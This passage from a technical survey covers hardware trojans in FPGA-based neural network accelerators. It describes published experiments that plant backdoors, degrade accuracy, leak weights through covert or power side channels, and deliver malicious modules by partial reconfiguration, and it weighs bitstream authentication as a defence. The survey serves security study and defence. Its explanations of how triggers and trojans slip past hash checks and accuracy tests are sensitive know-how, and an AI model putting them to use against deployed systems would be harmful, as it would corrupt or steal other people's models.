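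An attacker may not need a trojan to steal data. *Resurrection Attack* (Madabhushi, Mummidi and colleagues, 2024) tested memory protection on a Zynq UltraScale+ board running AMD's PetaLinux. One program wrote marker words into protected memory, and the hardware stopped a second program from reading them. After the first program ended, the second could read the leftover words because nothing had cleared the memory. This worked both when the protection was off and when the system had reassigned it to the second program. The attacker had the same privileges as other users but used a Xilinx debugger to find the physical memory addresses, which a more tightly configured system might not allow.

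However, a trojan can avoid checks that would detect a software attack. Suppose the host calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of the weights before each run and compares it with a stored value. This check would detect an attacker who alters the weights in main memory, but a malicious multiplication circuit could leave the weights unchanged and still produce wrong results. The model file and program would be correct, and the host would receive a normal report that the module had loaded.

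A trojan can also give an attacker access to software they could not otherwise reach. *Compromising FPGA SoCs using Malicious Hardware Blocks* describes an experiment on a Zynq chip running Linux, where circuits on the FPGA shared memory with the processor. A malicious core replaced the public key that a program used to verify system updates, so the program could then accept an attacker's update as genuine. This would be useful to someone who supplies a circuit but has no account on the system. An attacker with root could probably change the key directly.

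Alveo cards limit this kind of access. A module cannot create its own PCI Express packets, firewall circuits watch its connections to the shell, and a separate memory unit protects the host's memory. The module can still use the card's own memory, so these measures do not protect a neural network's data there. Some of them also depend on circuits in the shell, and a bitstream that writes outside its region might change those circuits.

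Persistence is a limited advantage because a malicious module disappears when the system loads another module into its region, which happens often in some accelerators. If an attacker loaded a malicious decoding module into PD-Swap once, it would last only until the system loaded the prefill module for the next prompt. The attacker could make it return by replacing the stored decoding file, but an administrator could then detect the change by comparing that file with the original.

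A trojan in the static region could last longer, because ordinary module swaps do not change most of that region. On an Alveo card, it might survive reinstalling the host's operating system. Xilinx requires a cold reboot to start an updated shell, which suggests that an ordinary restart does not reload it. But switching off the card would remove the trojan unless the attacker had also changed the flash memory.

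A hardware trojan makes most sense for an attacker who can supply a circuit or bitstream but does not control the host, such as a dishonest supplier. It could also suit someone who controls the host briefly and expects its owner to inspect or replace the software later. An attacker with lasting control of the inference program would usually not need one.

### Malicious modules sent over Ethernet

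The idea of attacking FPGAs through reconfiguration is older than the cloud services that now use reconfiguration. *FPGA Viruses*, an early paper, describes laboratory attempts to destroy a chip by loading a harmful circuit. Several of the attempts succeeded. The paper also considers how malicious configurations might spread between systems that reconfigure themselves at runtime.

Johnson and colleagues' 2017 study provides more direct evidence about delivery by partial reconfiguration. They sent malicious partial bitstreams over Ethernet to a development board with a Virtex-5, an older Xilinx FPGA. Their attacker is an administrator with permission to load modules. The system logs every load, so arbitrary changes would be traced to the administrator. The attacker instead waits for a scheduled, approved update and adds a malicious part to it.

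The experiments build on two earlier studies by members of the same group. In 2014 they extracted the secret key from an AES encryption circuit with a trojan sent over Ethernet. In 2015 they used partial reconfiguration to bias a random number generator. Both attacks loaded the trojan's own logic into the reconfigurable region. The 2017 version instead loads a controller that changes the speed of a clock in the static region. If the clock briefly runs too fast, the target circuit can store a value before it has finished calculating it, or a processor can skip an instruction.

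Johnson and colleagues tried this on four targets:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| AES encryption circuit | A single error reduced the possible keys from 2^128 to 2^8, or 256, and key recovery took less than ten minutes on a desktop computer |
| Random number generator | At the targeted positions, about 75% of the bits were zeros instead of the expected 50% |
| AES program on a small processor built in the FPGA | Skipped instructions left an output from which one simple operation recovered the key |
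| Cash-machine program on the same type of processor | The program skipped its password check and could go on to dispense money |

The altered random number generator failed every test in a standard statistical set that the normal one passed, so an owner who regularly tested its output would have had a good chance of noticing the attack. The cash-machine program was a demonstration on the same board, not an attack on a bank's equipment.

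The malicious files were small. They ranged from about 28 to 66 kB, compared with 3,890 kB for a full bitstream, so even the largest was less than 2% of the full size. The board's ICAP accepted one byte per clock cycle at 100 MHz, or 100 MB per second. The largest file would therefore take at least

66 kB / 100 MB/s = 0.66 ms

to load. The added circuits used between 8 and 98 lookup tables, in designs that already used about 6,400 to 8,000. The design software estimated that power consumption rose by no more than 4% and that the circuits' longest signal delays did not change. These estimates suggest that a simple check of power or speed could miss the addition, although measurements on a physical board might reveal more.

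The study shows that an authorised person can use a legitimate update path to deliver a harmful circuit. It is weaker evidence about what an outsider could do, because Johnson and colleagues built the target designs themselves, knew how their clocks worked, and assumed that the attacker could time the errors correctly. The attacker also started with permission to load modules. None of the targets was a neural network, but the delivery method does not depend on what the target computes.

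As a first defence, Johnson and colleagues suggest inspecting partial bitstreams for trojans, storing a list of hashes of those that pass, and having the FPGA reject any other file. This would stop the attack they describe if the inspection came after the attacker's last chance to change the file, and if the administrator could not edit the list. They argue that their trojan is harder to recognise than earlier ones because the file contains only a clock controller. That might help it pass the inspection, but a file changed afterwards without approval would fail the hash check, however harmless it looked.

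They also suggest limiting the clock to speeds at which the static circuits work correctly. This protects against a malicious clock controller even if the inspection misses it, but not against trojans that work in other ways. Other proposals include error detection in encryption circuits, checks that a processor has executed its program correctly, and built-in tests for circuits in the reconfigurable region.

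The paper expresses reluctance to rely on a fixed list of approved modules, because that would remove much of the flexibility that makes remote reconfiguration useful. It favors a protocol that lets the FPGA accept new modules from a trusted source. That protocol would need to address the paper's attack model, in which the trusted source includes a dishonest administrator. A neural network accelerator with only two or three modules would lose little flexibility by using a fixed list.

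The Amazon experiment by Klix and colleagues is stronger evidence about a commercial service because it needed only an ordinary customer account. However, the researchers loaded the circuit into their own rented FPGA, so they did not show that a customer could replace someone else's module.

### Have there been real attacks?

These studies of partial reconfiguration describe experiments and do not report a criminal or state attack that used it. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no attack has happened, because a module that existed only in configuration memory would disappear at power-off, and an operator who never examined that memory might not discover it. Such attacks are probably rare, though, because an attacker often has easier options in software.

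Researchers have put a trojan into the FPGA of a commercial product, though by altering the full bitstream rather than by partial reconfiguration. In *Interdiction in Practice*, Swierczynski, Fyrbiak and colleagues (2017) altered a Kingston USB drive that used a Xilinx FPGA to encrypt its owner's files. In their scenario, an attacker intercepts the drive during delivery, changes the bitstream in its flash memory and sends it on to the buyer. The altered drive still appeared to encrypt data, but an attacker who later obtained it could break the encryption using 32 known pairs of original and encrypted data. The work was a response to allegations that the US National Security Agency had intercepted equipment to install backdoors. The paper also notes that a flaw in a remote update system could let an attacker do something similar without handling the device.

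The nearest case in widely deployed equipment is a flaw in Cisco's network products that became public in May 2019. Some of these products used an FPGA as the root of trust for secure boot. Kataria, Housley and colleagues examined one of them, the ASR 1001-X router, in *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor*. Its FPGA loaded a full bitstream from flash memory and then checked the router's start-up software. If the software failed the check, the FPGA reset the main processor after about 100 seconds.

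The router's operating system could rewrite the flash memory, and neither the update program nor its driver authenticated the new bitstream. Kataria and colleagues changed the bitstream so that the FPGA could no longer reset the processor, which allowed modified start-up software to keep running. The change survived power cycles because it was in the flash memory, and it also blocked later updates to the FPGA. The attack required root access to the router, but the researchers found a second flaw that gave a logged-in remote user this access.

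Cisco (2019) listed dozens of affected routers, switches and firewalls in its advisory. An attacker would need administrator rights, access to the underlying operating system and an exploit written for that type of device. Cisco knew of demonstration code for the ASR 1001-X but not of any malicious use. It last updated the advisory in November 2019, so this statement does not cover later years.

The Cisco flaw had the same weakness as an embedded accelerator that accepts unsigned modules: software with root access could supply a new circuit, and nothing authenticated it. However, the flaw did not involve partial reconfiguration, and the altered circuit took effect only when the FPGA next loaded its full bitstream. Repair was harder than a software update because most of Cisco's fixes required reprogramming a hardware component on the customer's premises, and a failure during that process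 could mean replacing the device.

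## What could a malicious module do to neural network inference?

A malicious module could make a network give wrong answers on inputs that an attacker chooses, lower its overall accuracy, leak its weights or inputs, or stop it from working. Researchers have built trojans that change a network's answers on real FPGAs, and most of them enlarged the accelerator's circuit by less than 1%. However, they built these trojans into the design beforehand. Researchers have also shown that partial reconfiguration can deliver a trojan, but no published experiment appears to have used it to deliver one to a running neural network accelerator, so the possibility of that attack is inferred from the separate results.

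### Which signals can a module reach?

A module can change or copy any value that passes through it. In a neural network accelerator, these values are mainly weights (the numbers learned in training) and activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next). The final layer of a classifier produces a score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score becomes the output.

The module's job determines which of these it can access. Morales Monge and colleagues' exponential module receives only the numbers it transforms. PD-Swap's attention modules work on data from the whole prompt, but other circuits do the arithmetic that follows. A module that fetches its own data from memory may be able to read much more than it needs, unless the static region limits the addresses it can use. The static region usually supplies the clocks, although Johnson and colleagues' malicious modules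 changed the speed of one.

| Effect | What the module needs to reach | Why an accuracy test may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on chosen inputs | Weights, or activations and output scores | Ordinary test inputs do not contain the trigger |
| General loss of accuracy | Weights, activations, output scores or the connections between arithmetic units | The loss may begin after the test or be too small to stand out |
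| Leakage of weights or inputs | The data itself, memory traffic or the shared power supply, and a way to send out what it learns | The answers stay correct |
| Loss of service | Control signals, clocks or the shared power supply | The module may work normally until something triggers it |

### Wrong answers on chosen inputs

A network with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, such as a sticker on a road sign. In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put a backdoor into AMD's DPU, the accelerator that DPUConfig manages. They ran it on a ZCU104, a Zynq UltraScale+ board, with a VGG-16 image network they had trained to recognise German traffic signs.

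The DPU cannot hold a whole network, so it fetches the weights from main memory in pieces. The trojan is in the circuit that fetches them, where it compares each address with a stored list. When an address matches, the trojan replaces some of the incoming weights before the DPU uses them. The new weights make the network classify a stop sign as a right-of-way sign if a certain pattern covers 6.25% of the image. The trojan does not have to recognise this pattern, because the altered network does.

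With 30 replaced weights, the attack succeeded 78.15% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%. The unaltered network scored 94.49% on the DPU, down from 97.43% before it was converted to 8-bit numbers, so the conversion reduced accuracy much more than the trojan did. Replacing more weights raised the success rate to at most about 83%. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and did not slow it down.

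Checking the model file's hash would not reveal the attack. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the same 8-bit network running in software. Because the replaced weights are used for every image, comparing exact scores might expose them even on images without the pattern, if the software reproduces the accelerator's arithmetic exactly. Comparing only the chosen labels would be much less sensitive.

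*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the backdoor between the model and the hardware. The attacker alters the model slightly so that up to three neurons respond unusually strongly to a trigger pattern. A small circuit monitors a few bits of those neurons' activations and changes the output scores when it detects the strong response. Without the circuit, the altered model answers correctly even when the pattern is present, so a scan of the model finds no complete backdoor. The attack worked every time on three standard image datasets, with a negligible loss of accuracy on clean images. The smallest version added about 0.01% to the hardware's area and power use.

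HAMLOCK assumes a manufacturer that handles both the model and the hardware. Someone who supplies only a module would also need a way to change the weights, and the module would have to see both the chosen neurons and the final scores. Amgain and colleagues describe their trojan as undetectable by hardware tests but did not run any. They argue that a network has too many internal states for logic tests to find the rare one that activates the trojan.

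### General loss of accuracy

Other trojans make the network less reliable for everyone. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) attacks accelerators made with FINN, an open-source framework that turns a trained network into an FPGA circuit with a separate block for each layer. The attack modifies the framework so that it adds a trojan to the final layer's block without changing the trained model.

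The trojan counts inferences. At the fifth, it either alters one result and starts counting again, or alters every result from then on. It can add a large number to one class's score, subtract a large number from that score, or swap the scores of two classes. Ahmed and colleagues tested all six combinations of trigger and alteration on a PYNQ-Z1, a small Zynq board, with one network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and another for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

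| Alteration | When it acts | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Add to one score | Every fifth inference | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Add to one score | Always, from the fifth | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap two scores | Every fifth inference | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two scores | Always, from the fifth | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Subtract from one score | Every fifth inference | 91.43% | 83.29% |
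| Subtract from one score | Always, from the fifth | 84.33% | 78.84% |

Adding to one score makes the network give the same answer every time. Both datasets have ten classes, so that answer is right about one time in ten. If this happens at every fifth inference, the expected accuracy on MNIST is

4/5 × 92.96% + 1/5 × 10.12% ≈ 76.4%,

which is close to the measured 76.20%. If it happened at every thousandth inference, accuracy would fall by only about 0.08 percentage points. A test of 10,000 images could not distinguish this from ordinary variation. But a tester who compared each answer with that of a clean copy would still find about nine differences, so this comparison is a much better test than measuring accuracy.

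FINN's own check compares the generated circuit's output with a reference, but it uses a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the trojan's counter never reaches five. Running a few inputs in a row without a reset would have exposed every configuration that changes the answers to those inputs, although a trojan with a longer count would need a longer test.

The trojan increased the number of lookup tables by up to 6.71% in the MNIST design and 2.50% in the larger CIFAR-10 design. Power changed by about 0.01 watts. The slowest MNIST version processed about 3.5% fewer images per second than the clean one. Someone with a clean version could notice these differences, but someone who received only the finished accelerator would have nothing to compare it with.

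Accuracy can also decline slowly. In *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues built six trojans that gradually alter the weights of LeNet-5, a small image network, on a Zybo Z7-20 board. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 83.6 percentage points, to 15.2%. The trojans used at most 136 lookup tables. An operator might at first blame such a decline on a change in the input data.

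An earlier paper, *Hardware Trojan Attacks on the Reconfigurable Interconnections* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), targeted the connections between an accelerator's arithmetic units. The accelerator regroups these units for filters of different sizes by switching multiplexers. This is not partial reconfiguration, because it does not rewrite configuration memory. The trojan flips a multiplexer's control signal, which sends one group's result into another group's sum or leaves out part of a sum.

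In one version, the trojan acted whenever the accelerator used a particular filter setting. Accuracy fell from 98.21% to 8.93% for LeNet, and to 10% for two larger networks, AlexNet (from 86.82%) and VGG (from 90.26%). Any accuracy test that used this setting would reveal the problem. In another version, the trigger was a 20-bit pattern in the image data, and accuracy fell to 86.20% for LeNet, 72.73% for AlexNet and 78.75% for VGG. (The paper's abstract presents 8.93% to 86.20% as the accuracy lost, but its results show that this is the accuracy that remained.) The trojan added 228 lookup tables to a design with 84,350, an increase of 0.27%.

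The trojan described in *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) needs an even smaller circuit. Neurons in a spiking network communicate by brief pulses called spikes. The trojan monitors one neuron and, after that neuron produces a certain sequence of spikes, makes it fire continuously. The extra spikes spread through the later layers and distort the network's final answer.

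The FPGA test used a network that recognises the four suits of playing cards, again on a ZCU104 board. Once the trojan was triggered, the network answered "hearts" every time, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 25%, the same as guessing. The trojan added 62 lookup tables to the design's 44,704, an increase of 0.14%, and raised its power from 3.516 to 3.517 watts. The attacker in this study has a lot of control, because the same company designs the accelerator, trains the customer's network and supplies the compiler that maps the network onto the chip.

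### Leaking weights and inputs

A company may spend a lot of money training a network, so its weights are worth stealing. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, describe a trojan that reads weights from on-chip memory and hides them in a device's normal Wi-Fi transmissions. An attacker within Wi-Fi range collects them. Each transmitted frame (a packet of radio data, unrelated to configuration frames) carries one stolen byte, so a network with *N* weights of *b* bits each needs

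*N* × *b* / 8

frames. Five million 8-bit weights would take five million frames. If the device sent 1,000 frames a second, the theft would take about 83 minutes. Barbaza and colleagues tested four networks and found that even the largest could leak within two hours over a fast, stable connection. The trojan increased the transmitter design's logic by about 1%.

The prototype did not include an accelerator because the board's FPGA was too small, so it received the weights from outside. The experiment shows that the radio channel works, but not that the trojan can take weights from a working accelerator. Part of the trojan also sits inside the Wi-Fi transmitter, which an accelerator module would usually be unable to access, so such a module would need another way to send the weights out.

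A trojan can also monitor memory traffic for clues to a network's structure, because layers of different sizes read and write different amounts of data. *DNN model theft through trojan side-channel on edge FPGA accelerator* (Chandrasekar, Lam and Thambipillai, 2024) used a trojan to track memory transactions in the Versatile Tensor Accelerator, a widely used design, and work out the architecture of the network it was running.

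A module may be able to learn about an accelerator's inputs without any connection to it. All the circuits on an FPGA share a power supply, and when one of them switches many signals at once, the voltage drops slightly and signals elsewhere slow down. A neighbouring module can measure this delay with a small sensor circuit. *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (2020) describes using such measurements to recover images of handwritten digits that a neural network was processing. The best recovered image had a correlation with the original of 79% on local boards and 72% on Amazon's F1 servers.

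In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) extended this to colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. They measured only the network's first layer, running on its own in favourable conditions, and assumed that the attacker knows the network's architecture. Machine learning software then enlarged and coloured the results, so some detail in the pictures is invented. Etim and colleagues point out that the attack would not yet work between Amazon's customers, who do not share FPGAs. The risk may be more immediate on a board with two reconfigurable regions, where a malicious module could already run beside a genuine accelerator.

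These leaks can leave the network's outputs unchanged, so an accuracy test cannot be relied on to find them, however many inputs it uses. Defenders would have to examine the circuit, its memory accesses or the data leaving the device.

### Loss of service

The simplest way for a module to stop inference is to never signal that it has finished. In PD-Swap, a malicious prefill module could leave the system waiting this way. The operator could recover by setting a time limit and reloading the genuine module, as long as its stored file was still intact.

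A module could also disrupt its neighbours through the shared power supply. In *PWNN*, Xu, Meschkov and colleagues (2026) used FINN to build a neural network that behaves normally on ordinary inputs but draws a lot of power on specially chosen ones. The resulting voltage drop can slow signals in other circuits enough to make those circuits store wrong values. The network passed AMD's design checks because it consists of ordinary logic and its high power draw depends on its inputs.

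Xu and colleagues produced errors this way in an AES encryption circuit and an adder, on a PYNQ-Z2 and a ZCU104. They did not test the attack on a neural network, though a late signal could corrupt its arithmetic too. They also cite earlier work in which similar voltage drops crashed an entire FPGA system. After such a crash, the board would have to reload its full bitstream, and every module would lose its unfinished work. A voltage drop during a module swap can also cause random faults in the new module, but these are different from a designed trojan.

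### Why a rare trigger escapes testing

Suppose that a trigger occurs by chance with probability *p* for each input, and that testers run *n* independent inputs. Each input has a probability of 1 − *p* of not containing the trigger, so the probability that the whole test misses it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs and a test of 10,000 inputs, this is

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99.

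The test would therefore miss the trojan about 99% of the time. Testers would need about three million inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. A network with 94% accuracy would make about 180,000 ordinary mistakes on that many inputs, so they would not notice one more unless they compared every answer with a clean copy's.

The same trigger would activate the trojan by accident two or three times a day in a camera system that processes 30 images a second, or about 2.6 million a day.

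Hou and colleagues measured how often triggers of different lengths occurred by chance in 50,000 ordinary images:

| Length of trigger | CIFAR-10 images that activated it | MNIST images that activated it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 99.98% | 86.23% |
| 12 bits | 94.99% | 30.49% |
| 16 bits | 37.53% | 4.15% |
| 20 bits | 5.42% | 0.45% |
| 24 bits | Almost none | Almost none |

A test of 1,000 MNIST images would miss the 20-bit trigger only about 1% of the time, since (1 − 0.0045)^1,000 ≈ 0.01. The same test would probably miss a 24-bit trigger.

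The formula also assumes that the trigger occurs in ordinary data, but an attacker can choose one that does not. Raptis and colleagues report that their spike pattern never occurred in the 1,341 samples of a gesture dataset. This is weak evidence of how rare the pattern is, because they selected it to be absent from the data. Even without that selection, finding none in that many samples would be compatible with a rate as high as one in 450.

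Testers could instead construct inputs to activate every possible trigger. For a spiking network with 1,790 neurons and trigger patterns of up to ten time steps, Raptis and colleagues estimate that this would take about 18 million inputs. Constructing one input took about two minutes on another network. At that rate, a single computer would need about 70 years. Testers could save time by concentrating on the neurons that affect accuracy most.

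Counters like the one in FINN-Tro are deterministic. If a counter starts at zero and acts at the millionth inference, a test of 10,000 inputs will miss it, but an uninterrupted test of a million will reach it.

### What would runtime delivery change?

Warnecke and colleagues came closest to testing runtime delivery. Their trojan circuit was in the DPU from the start but stayed inactive until a later bitstream update supplied the replacement weights. They note that someone with access to the bitstream could also insert the whole trojan after deployment, though they did not test this. Albartus and colleagues showed that circuits can be added to a running FPGA and removed again, and Johnson and colleagues delivered trojans by partial reconfiguration, but neither group attacked a neural network. Their results suggest that an accelerator trojan could arrive the same way, because the chip loads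 the trojan's frames like any others. The success rates and circuit sizes above might change when the trojan has to fit into a swappable module.

The main advantage for an attacker is that the trojan need not be present during acceptance tests, so even a perfect test would not find it. The trojan might not need a trigger, since the attacker could load it only when they wanted it to act. A trojan that acts all the time is easier to detect, but only if someone tests the accelerator again after the trojan is loaded.

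The attacker could also build the module after deployment, once the victim has chosen a network, and target that network from the start. Warnecke and colleagues, by contrast, made their trojan programmable because a chip's manufacturer usually does not know which network the chip will run.

The attacker can also remove the trojan by reloading the genuine module, so an investigator who examined the FPGA afterwards would find the correct circuit. The remaining evidence might be a record of the trojan being loaded, or wrong answers that the genuine module cannot reproduce.

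Runtime delivery also limits the trojan's size, because the region must hold both the trojan and the circuit that does the genuine module's work. Both often fit, since the trojans described here needed between 62 and about 900 extra lookup tables and smaller modules leave part of their region unused. However, a nearly full region may lack room for a trojan that stores many replacement weights.

The module must also use the region's existing connections. A trojan like FINN-Tro needs the final scores, so it would not work in a module that handles only attention or a single mathematical function. A trojan in such a module could corrupt the module's results, but the attacker would have less control over the final answer unless the reconfiguration file also rewrote circuits outside the region.

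The trojan's extra logic must also finish within the clock period that the static region provides, or the module will make errors even before the trojan acts. The module must deliver its results when the rest of the accelerator is ready to read them.

Frequent swapping makes counter-based triggers less useful, because a counter inside a module normally resets at each load. PD-Swap reloads its decoding module for every prompt, so a trojan that waited for a million tokens would act only if a single answer reached that length, which would take about ten hours even at the system's best speed. A trigger that depends on the input would avoid this problem, because the triggering input could appear in the first prompt after a load.

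## What does authentication of a partial bitstream check, and which devices do it?

Most of the attacks described so far depend on the chip accepting a file that its owner did not approve. Authentication, a cryptographic check meant to prevent this, shows that a bitstream comes from someone who holds a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. AMD's Zynq and Versal chips, its newest Spartan chips and Altera's Agilex chips can check signatures on partial bitstreams, but on most of them the owner has to make the check compulsory. AMD's Virtex and Kintex chips lack this check, although they offer some protection for encrypted files.

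### Encryption, tags and signatures

Encryption hides the contents of a file, which stops competitors from copying a company's design. On its own, it does not show that the file is unaltered. A common method, AES in counter mode, uses the key to generate a stream of secret bits and combines it with the data by XOR (the result is 1 wherever the two bits differ). If the data is 1101 and the secret stream is 0110, the encrypted file contains

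1101 XOR 0110 = 1011.

An attacker who flips the second bit changes the file to 1111, and the chip then decrypts it as

1111 XOR 0110 = 1001.

The attacker has flipped the second bit of the original data without needing the key. In a bitstream, that bit could be an entry in a lookup table. An attacker who also had an unencrypted copy of the module could work out the secret stream used to encrypt it and substitute any other module of the same length.

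An authentication tag prevents this. The sender calculates a short value from a secret key and every bit of the file, and attaches it. For a key *k* and a file *m*, the tag is

*t* = MAC(*k*, *m*),

where MAC stands for message authentication code. The chip repeats the calculation on the file it receives and accepts the file only if the results match. Unlike a CRC, a tag depends on a secret. Someone who wants to forge an *n*-bit tag without the key has to guess, and a guess succeeds once in 2^*n* attempts on average.

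AMD's 7 series chips use a separate authentication tag, called an HMAC, alongside encryption, according to AMD's *Encryption and Authentication* (2023). UltraScale and later generations use AES-GCM, which combines counter-mode encryption with an authentication tag.

The chip checks a tag with the same key the sender used to make it, so an attacker who extracts the key from one board can forge modules for every board that shares it. The shared key also makes it harder to buy modules from several suppliers, because AMD requires all encrypted bitstreams for a chip to use the same key. A supplier who encrypts its own module would therefore hold the key to the whole design. The owner can avoid this by collecting the suppliers' files and encrypting them itself.

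In a public-key scheme, the signer hashes the file and uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. The chip hashes the file it receives and uses the matching public key to check the signature. AMD's *Data Integrity* (2025) points out that stealing the public key from a product is of little use, because current technology cannot derive the private key from it. A signature does not hide the file's contents, so owners who also want secrecy have to encrypt the file. Efinix's *Security Feature*, for example, lets designers choose encryption, signatures or both for Efinix FPGAs.

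Neither a tag nor a signature shows what the circuit does, so a module that already contained a trojan when the owner signed it would pass authentication.

### From a fuse to an accepted module

An attacker could sign a malicious module with their own private key and include the matching public key in the file. The chip must therefore check that the public key is the owner's. Manufacturers provide electronic fuses for this, which the owner can program once and nobody can reset.

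The Zynq UltraScale+ uses RSA signatures with 4,096-bit keys and a 384-bit SHA-3 hash, according to Xilinx's *Use Secure Boot Features to Protect Your Design*. The owner stores only a hash of the public key in the device's fuses, because the whole key would take more than ten times as many. The owner also programs a fuse that makes RSA signatures compulsory at start-up.

There are two levels of keys. A primary key approves secondary keys, and a secondary key signs the files. The chip accepts a signed module after these steps:

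1. It hashes the primary public key supplied with the file and compares the result with the fuses.
2. It uses the primary public key to check the signature on the secondary public key.
3. It uses the secondary public key to check the signature on the bitstream.
4. If everything matches, the firmware sends the bitstream to the configuration port.

The owner needs the primary private key only to approve secondary keys, so the primary key can stay offline the rest of the time. Each secondary key has a number that the chip compares with its fuses, so the owner can revoke a stolen key. In Xilinx's example, four secondary keys sign the boot software and Linux, and a fifth signs the bitstream.

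The software that checks modules has to be genuine too. Xilinx's *Zynq Ultrascale+ MPSoC Security Features* describes a security unit with permanent code in a 128 KB read-only memory and dedicated circuits for AES-GCM, SHA-3 and RSA. This code checks the first boot loader, which then checks the PMU firmware. The PMU firmware checks modules later, when Linux sends a request to load them. If either boot check were missing, an attacker could replace the firmware that checks modules.

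On the Agilex 7, a built-in controller called the Secure Device Manager authenticates partial bitstreams. Altera's *Vendor Authorized Boot (HPS-First) Tutorial Example Design User Guide* shows how to create one signing key for FPGA designs and another for the processor's software. Each key has its own permissions, so someone who steals the software key should not be able to approve a new circuit.

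AMD also has a mode, boot header authentication, in which the owner does not program the fuses. According to AMD's *Versal Authentication Support*, developers can skip the key's hash in this mode because only fuse-based authentication needs it. This is convenient for testing, but nothing connects the public key to the owner, so an attacker could sign a file with any key and it would still pass.

### Which chips can check a module?

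The table compares the main families. Its last column concerns files that lack a valid tag or signature.

| Chips | Check on partial bitstreams | What performs it | When it refuses an unapproved file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtex and Kintex, 7 series | None listed by AMD | – | After an encrypted start, external ports refuse unencrypted files, but the ICAP accepts them |
| Virtex and Kintex, UltraScale and UltraScale+ | Probably a tag on encrypted files, but no signature | Configuration logic | As for the 7 series |
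| Zynq UltraScale+ | RSA signature, tag or both | Firmware | Probably whenever the owner has set the RSA fuse |
| Versal | RSA or elliptic-curve signature, tag or both | Firmware | Depends on the owner's settings |
| Spartan UltraScale+ | Hash-based signature (or elliptic-curve on larger chips), tag or both | Firmware | Depends on the owner's settings |
| Agilex 7 | Elliptic-curve signature | Secure Device Manager | Once the owner has programmed a root key |
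| PolarFire | Tag on every device bitstream (partial loads not described) | System controller | Always, but the key may be a factory default |

AMD's documents seem to disagree about whether Virtex and Kintex chips can authenticate partial bitstreams. According to AMD's 2023 rules for partial reconfiguration, only Zynq chips support this, while Virtex and Kintex chips can authenticate only the first full bitstream. However, Xilinx (2023) describes AES-GCM on the UltraScale generations as authenticating every encrypted bitstream, and AMD allows encrypted partial bitstreams on these chips.

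The likely explanation is that the rules use "authentication" to mean RSA signatures. Xilinx states that RSA cannot be combined with partial reconfiguration on UltraScale chips. To check an RSA signature, the chip first copies the whole bitstream into its own memory. This is possible at start-up, but during a partial load the running design probably occupies the memory that the chip would need. AMD's *Generating Encrypted and Authenticated Files for UltraScale and UltraScale+* (2025) still refers readers to Xilinx's document for RSA, so the restriction has probably not changed. (The RSA check also has a known flaw on chips that do not enforce encryption, according to AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024).)

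An encrypted partial bitstream on an UltraScale chip should therefore carry an AES-GCM tag. If the check fails on a full bitstream, the chip does not start the design, and either loads a fallback or disables its configuration interface until a reset. It is less clear how much the tag helps during a partial load, because the chip is already running and the protection depends on whether it checks the tag before or after it writes the frames.

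Encryption can also make swaps slower. To make the key harder to extract by measuring power consumption, UltraScale chips can divide a bitstream into short messages, each with its own key. Xilinx's default setting more than doubles the file's size. The 3.86 MB module from the earlier example would then take over 9.6 ms to pass through an UltraScale+ ICAP instead of about 4.8 ms. Longer messages add only about 15%, or 0.7 ms. On the 7 series, encrypted files have to enter the ICAP one byte at a time instead of four. At 100 MHz, the same module would take at least

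3.86 MB / 100 MB/s = 38.6 ms,

which is longer than the 33 ms between images in the earlier camera example.

A more serious problem is that AMD still allows unencrypted partial bitstreams through the ICAP after an encrypted start, because it considers this port trusted. The fuses that require encryption or RSA apply only to external configuration ports. An attacker who can get the configuration controller to forward a file to the ICAP therefore does not need the key. Alveo cards load their modules through the ICAP, so the signature check in the management driver matters more than the chip's own encryption.

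Zynq chips have better support for authentication. AMD's December 2025 guide lists signed partial bitstreams among the types that Linux can load. AMD's older *Dynamic Function eXchange through ICAP for Zynq Devices* states that the loading software for the Zynq UltraScale+ supported only partial bitstreams without encryption or authentication, but the 2025 guide is the better source on current software.

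Newer AMD families support signatures more widely. AMD's *Device Specific Special Features* (2026) lists authentication and encryption for partial images on two Versal generations and Spartan UltraScale+. AMD says firmware on the Spartan chips handles full and partial loads. The three smallest Spartan models in AMD's *Spartan UltraScale+ Authentication Header* (2026) use LMS, a signature method built entirely from hashes. Cryptographers expect such methods to withstand quantum computers, which could break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Larger models also offer an elliptic-curve method.

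On Agilex chips, developers encrypt and sign each module much as they would a full design, according to Intel (2022). All modules must use the static region's encryption key unless the owner has enabled support for several authorities. Sharing this key is less of a problem than on UltraScale chips because signing uses a different key (Intel's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025)), so a supplier who knows the encryption key still cannot sign a module.

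Microchip's PolarFire chips are stricter. According to Microchip's *Bitstream Encryption and Authentication*, they never accept an unencrypted bitstream and never decrypt one before authenticating it. This description covers the device's bitstream in general, so it is not evidence about partial reconfiguration. If the owner does not set a key, the system uses a factory default. Any customer's design software can presumably produce files for that default key, so a valid tag would not show that the file came from the owner.

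### Checking a file that does not fit on the chip

Because a Zynq bitstream has to be stored in external memory, an attacker could change it after the firmware checks the signature but before it reaches the configuration port. The attacker could be a program with root access, a person with access to the memory chips, or a malicious module already running in another region that can write to main memory.

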